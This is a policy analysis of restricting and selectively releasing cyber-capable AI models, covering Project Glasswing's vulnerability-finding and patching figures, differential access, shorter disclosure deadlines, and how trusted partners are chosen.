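The most useful detail in an announcement is a named threshold. In August, OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so readers could look up the definition of Critical and compare later results with it. When OpenAI explained that GPT-6.1 Astra had not quite met "the bar", it identified the kind of failure but not how well the model would have had to behave. An announcement that calls a model too dangerous to release, without saying which ability is dangerous or by what measure, is compatible with almost any motive.

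Published results let outsiders check a developer's claims about risk. They should include failures as well as the most impressive successes. For a model that finds software flaws, useful figures include the number of attempts, the cost of each success and the share of warnings that were false. Schneier and Lie argue that developers should have to disclose such totals. A developer has good reason not to describe unrepaired flaws, but it can report how many there were without helping an attacker.

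Outside confirmation can change an estimate more than the restriction itself. In the invented example, a restricted model had a 41% chance of having crossed the threshold. Suppose an independent tester reports dangerous ability in 75% of models that have crossed it and 15% of those that have not. A positive report would raise the estimate from 41% to 77%. This assumes that the tester's errors are independent of the developer's. A tester that only repeated the developer's tests with the developer's tools would probably repeat the developer's errors too. Confirmation is also more convincing from someone with no product to sell, such as a public institute or the maintainers of the affected software, than from a rival security company.

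It also matters whether the developer says what would end the restriction. OpenAI tied its paused training run to new safety and security requirements and restarted the run once they were in place. Outsiders could not inspect all of those requirements, but they knew what had supposedly changed. Anthropic's condition for Mythos Preview was better safeguards, and the public could later look at the bug bounty and the government tests of Fable 5. If Anthropic had also published in April how well those safeguards had to perform, Marcus and his opponents could have checked whether it met its own standard before it began selling the model.

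## Who receives early access and what the delay achieves

A restriction can reduce risk even if outsiders learn little from it, because it gives defenders time to prepare. Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for giving defenders a capability before attackers can have it. In Project Glasswing, an example of this approach, partners searched their own software for flaws and Anthropic searched widely used open-source programs.

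The argument for differential access has three premises:

- Defenders can act on what the model finds.
- They can act before others obtain equal ability.
- The chosen partners protect the systems that matter.

A power company with a list of flaws it can't repair is no safer than before, and it is less safe if somebody steals the list.

### The 2025 proposal

Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) proposed differential access about ten months before Glasswing began, in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. The web summary of the report, *Asymmetry by Design*, recommends that developers spread lower-risk tools widely and encourage defenders to adopt them. For medium-risk tools, it recommends that developers control distribution and put certain defenders first. A follow-up IAPS memo, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*,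 also calls for limits on high-risk abilities that could threaten national security.

The proposal therefore asks developers both to keep a model from attackers and to help defenders use it. A later article by the same writers in Lawfare, a law and security publication, argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into defence for the organisations that need it most.

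### What the partners found

About 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly the first month, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing*. Most found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

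Outsiders can't check most of this, because the partners have not published the flaws. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the lack of detail "a big problem". Anthropic's reason for withholding details is sound while the flaws remain open, but weakens as partners fix them. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic loosened its confidentiality terms in May so that partners could share findings outside the programme.

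Mozilla's fixes to Firefox are one sign that partners have repaired many of the flaws they found. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release, and Anthropic says Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But nobody has published a total, and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public count leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own software.

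### How much open-source maintainers repaired

The public count covers open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives figures for November on its disclosure dashboard.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
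| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100 a month, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

Many of those reports may not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without an independent check and warns that they may contain false positives. Outside security firms had checked the other 1,862. Even if every patch had fixed one of these checked flaws, maintainers would have patched only about a third of them.

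VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, compared with Anthropic's 629, and only 15 more than in early September. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic counted every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of repair, though the company notes that users may not have installed the patches. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

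VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as evidence against the claim that the flaws were dangerous, but a programme that repaired flaws before attackers could use them would produce the same result.

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That average can include only flaws that had already been patched, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported at the time. It leaves out slower repairs that were still unfinished and would have raised it. The typical repair must take much longer than two weeks, since most reports were still unpatched in November.

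### Why repairs are slow

Before a flaw goes to a maintainer, a person usually has to reproduce it, judge its severity, check that no fix exists and write a report. Anthropic says this human review is what limits how fast flaws are disclosed. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but fewer than a third as many had gone to maintainers through this review.

Maintainers then have to do much of the work again. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, security reports to the program curl had doubled within a year. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers examined 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automatic scanner, rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity. Anthropic had opened the scanner to projects in October, and many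 of those that joined asked for unreviewed findings. This reduced Anthropic's backlog by passing the checking to the maintainers.

Companies that fix their own code don't face these delays. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, had used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 flaws found mainly with Mythos Preview, the restricted model. The two sets of flaws may differ in severity, and Opus 4.7 would have missed some that Mythos Preview could find. Still, many defenders in May probably needed people to make repairs more than they needed a stronger model.

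### The time until others catch up

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, had about the same cyber ability as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. This implies a lag of about four months, which is consistent with UK AISI's estimate.

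Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, ended much of Glasswing's head start. Z.ai planned to publish the weights at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), stated that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Z.ai's model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

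If maintainers patched at a steady rate between May and November, they had fixed about 400 of the open-source flaws by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. Thousands of possible flaws remained, though an attacker with GLM-5.3 would still have to find them. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, but that was little more than a month after the release.

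Z.ai also used differential access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks would be too short for most of the repairs in Anthropic's record, but could be enough for a company that has its own engineers and can update its customers' software automatically.

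### A six-month lead and a nine-month repair

Let *L* be the defenders' lead in months and *r* the time from starting work on a flaw to installing the fix. If defenders start on the first day, then

months exposed = *r* − *L*, or zero if *r* is less than *L*.

Without early access, defenders would start repairs when attackers get the same ability, and the flaw would be exposed for all *r* months. The table compares two repairs with a six-month lead. Defenders get the model in month 0, and attackers get an equally capable one in month 6.

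| | Three-month repair | Nine-month repair |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired with early access | Month 3 | Month 9 |
| Exposed with early access | Never | Months 6 to 9 |
| Repaired without early access | Month 9 | Month 15 |
| Exposed without early access | Months 6 to 9 | Months 6 to 15 |

Early access fully protects the system with the three-month repair. For the other system, the lead does not help if an attacker finds the flaw in month 6, while it is still unrepaired, and needs to break in only once. If the attacker needs more than three months to find the flaw, the repair comes first and the lead has helped. A lead shorter than the repair time can therefore still protect some systems, but it is least useful for the most obvious flaws, which attackers will find first.

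A patch protects users only once they install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw it fixes. The Atlantic Council cites a test in which Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each. A hospital that waits months to install updates could be in more danger after a patch comes out than before.

### Shorter deadlines for repair

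Anthropic has concluded that it can't count on flaws staying secret for long. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it announced that from January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. Google's Project Zero, which also hunts for flaws, will shorten its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

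Anthropic's reason is that different models increasingly find the same bugs. VulnCheck's data fit this claim, since ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Some of that rise may come from a change in record-keeping.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of rediscovering a given flaw each month. The chance is then 10% over 30 days and 27% over 90. A shorter deadline reduces this risk if it makes maintainers fix the flaw sooner. If they can't, every attacker can learn about the flaw from Anthropic's announcement on day 30. Maintainers who already have too many reports may miss more deadlines under the new policy. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many findings, and to supply a patch or other mitigation where possible.

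Anthropic will also negotiate the timetable for flaws that take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure. Some of the systems with these flaws are among the most important for differential access to protect, and a lead of four to seven months may be too short for them.

### Why a delay does less for biology

The argument is weaker for biological risk because a model that can help design a virus doesn't give defenders anything equivalent to a patch. A software maker that finds a flaw knows what to fix, but a vaccine maker would have to guess which of many possible pathogens an attacker would choose. Even for a known virus, the exceptionally fast Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19 took almost 11 months from publication of the genetic sequence to the first authorisation.

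Improving the screening of DNA orders would be a better use of a delay. Companies that make DNA for laboratories can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, but a model might design an unfamiliar sequence that has a similar effect and passes the check. With early access, a screening company could have the model redesign harmless proteins, see which designs its software failed to recognise, and update the software. This is similar to patching a security flaw, and a few months might be enough. The update would not stop an attacker who ordered from a company that doesn't screen or who made the DNA themselves.

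Governments could also prepare countermeasures that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as stockpiling masks, cleaning the air in public buildings or testing sewage for signs of an outbreak. Much of this takes years, so a delay of several months helps mainly where the work is already under way. The estimates of how far Chinese models trail are for cyber tasks, and the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

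Delaying a model's release may still be worthwhile for biological risk because it keeps the model from attackers. But that benefit ends when an equally capable model becomes available, unless someone has used the time to strengthen defences.

### Who chooses the partners

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself. They included 12 large technology firms, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, according to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. These choices were sensible because a fix to Windows protects every hospital that runs Windows and installs the update. However, IAPS found that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved. Anthropic said the June expansion focused on power, water, healthcare and communications.

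Under Executive Order 14409, developers that join the voluntary framework choose trusted partners together with the government. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure, but the order includes no criteria for choosing partners. Government involvement could improve the choice. IAPS argues that developers can't see the whole range of threats, while officials have classified intelligence about which systems foreign attackers are trying to enter.

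Elsewhere in the order, the White House told the homeland security department to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which patches come first. A working clearinghouse could save maintainers from receiving the same report from several AI companies.

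### Objections to selective access

Early access to a restricted model is commercially valuable because a security firm that has it can offer its customers something its rivals can't. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. If a developer doesn't publish its criteria, a rejected firm can't tell whether it failed a reasonable test or the developer favoured a large customer. Developers can reply that in April they had to choose quickly, and that any short list leaves out deserving applicants. This reply becomes less convincing as a programme grows, because the developer has had time to write down its rules.

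Government involvement adds the risk of political pressure. Officials could keep a company off the list because of an unrelated dispute, or limit how many partners a disfavoured developer may have. The White House was in a separate dispute with Anthropic when it opposed a longer list of Glasswing partners in the spring. Anthropic was able to expand the programme in June, so the episode doesn't prove retaliation. But retaliation would be hard to detect in such a case, because outsiders had no published standard for judging the decision.

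In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo of AISLE argues that limiting access can also widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Both companies sell competing products, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives.

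The best reply is that most small operators run software that others wrote. A rural hospital with no security staff could do little with Mythos 5, but it benefits when the maker of its patient-records system uses the model. The hospital gets no such benefit if that maker is also too small to be chosen, or if the hospital doesn't install the updates. An operator under attack may also need a strong model immediately. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes verified and logged access for qualified defenders, with emergency admission during a major incident.

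### Organisations outside the United States

Foreign organisations lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, less than two weeks after Glasswing had expanded to more than 15 countries. The Commerce Department's order lasted 18 days, but it may affect trust for longer. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports concern about the reliability of American AI services. A foreign bank that builds its defences around Mythos now has to plan for losing the model without notice. An open-weight model avoids that risk because the bank can run a copy on its own computers, where no one else can switch it off. Excluding foreign customers may therefore lead some of them to choose Chinese models.

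The American government can reply that its own networks come first, and that foreign organisations also benefit when American companies repair software used worldwide. But a German hospital may depend on German software that no American partner has examined. Attackers could also use a weakness in a foreign bank or supplier to reach American companies that do business with it. Both risks are reasons to give early access to the organisations that maintain important foreign software, even if most foreign users have to wait.

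### Published criteria for trusted partners

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the heads of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, so they might, for example, admit organisations that maintain software used in many hospitals, regardless of their size or whether officials like them.

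The proposal also addresses the NSA's power to both set and apply the classified threshold. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict other work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but the federation argues that this is manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and trained staff.

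Officials might object that attackers could use a published list of partners to choose targets. NIST could publish the criteria and keep the names secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to check that officials had followed them. An inspector or a congressional committee could compare the secret list with the published criteria.

Criteria based on function would make favouritism and political pressure easier to challenge. They would not increase the number of repairs unless they also considered whether an applicant can fix the flaws it learns about. Glasswing's record suggests asking each applicant how many confirmed flaws it can fix in a month and how quickly its users install updates. An applicant with an important system but poor answers may need engineers and money before it can make good use of early access.
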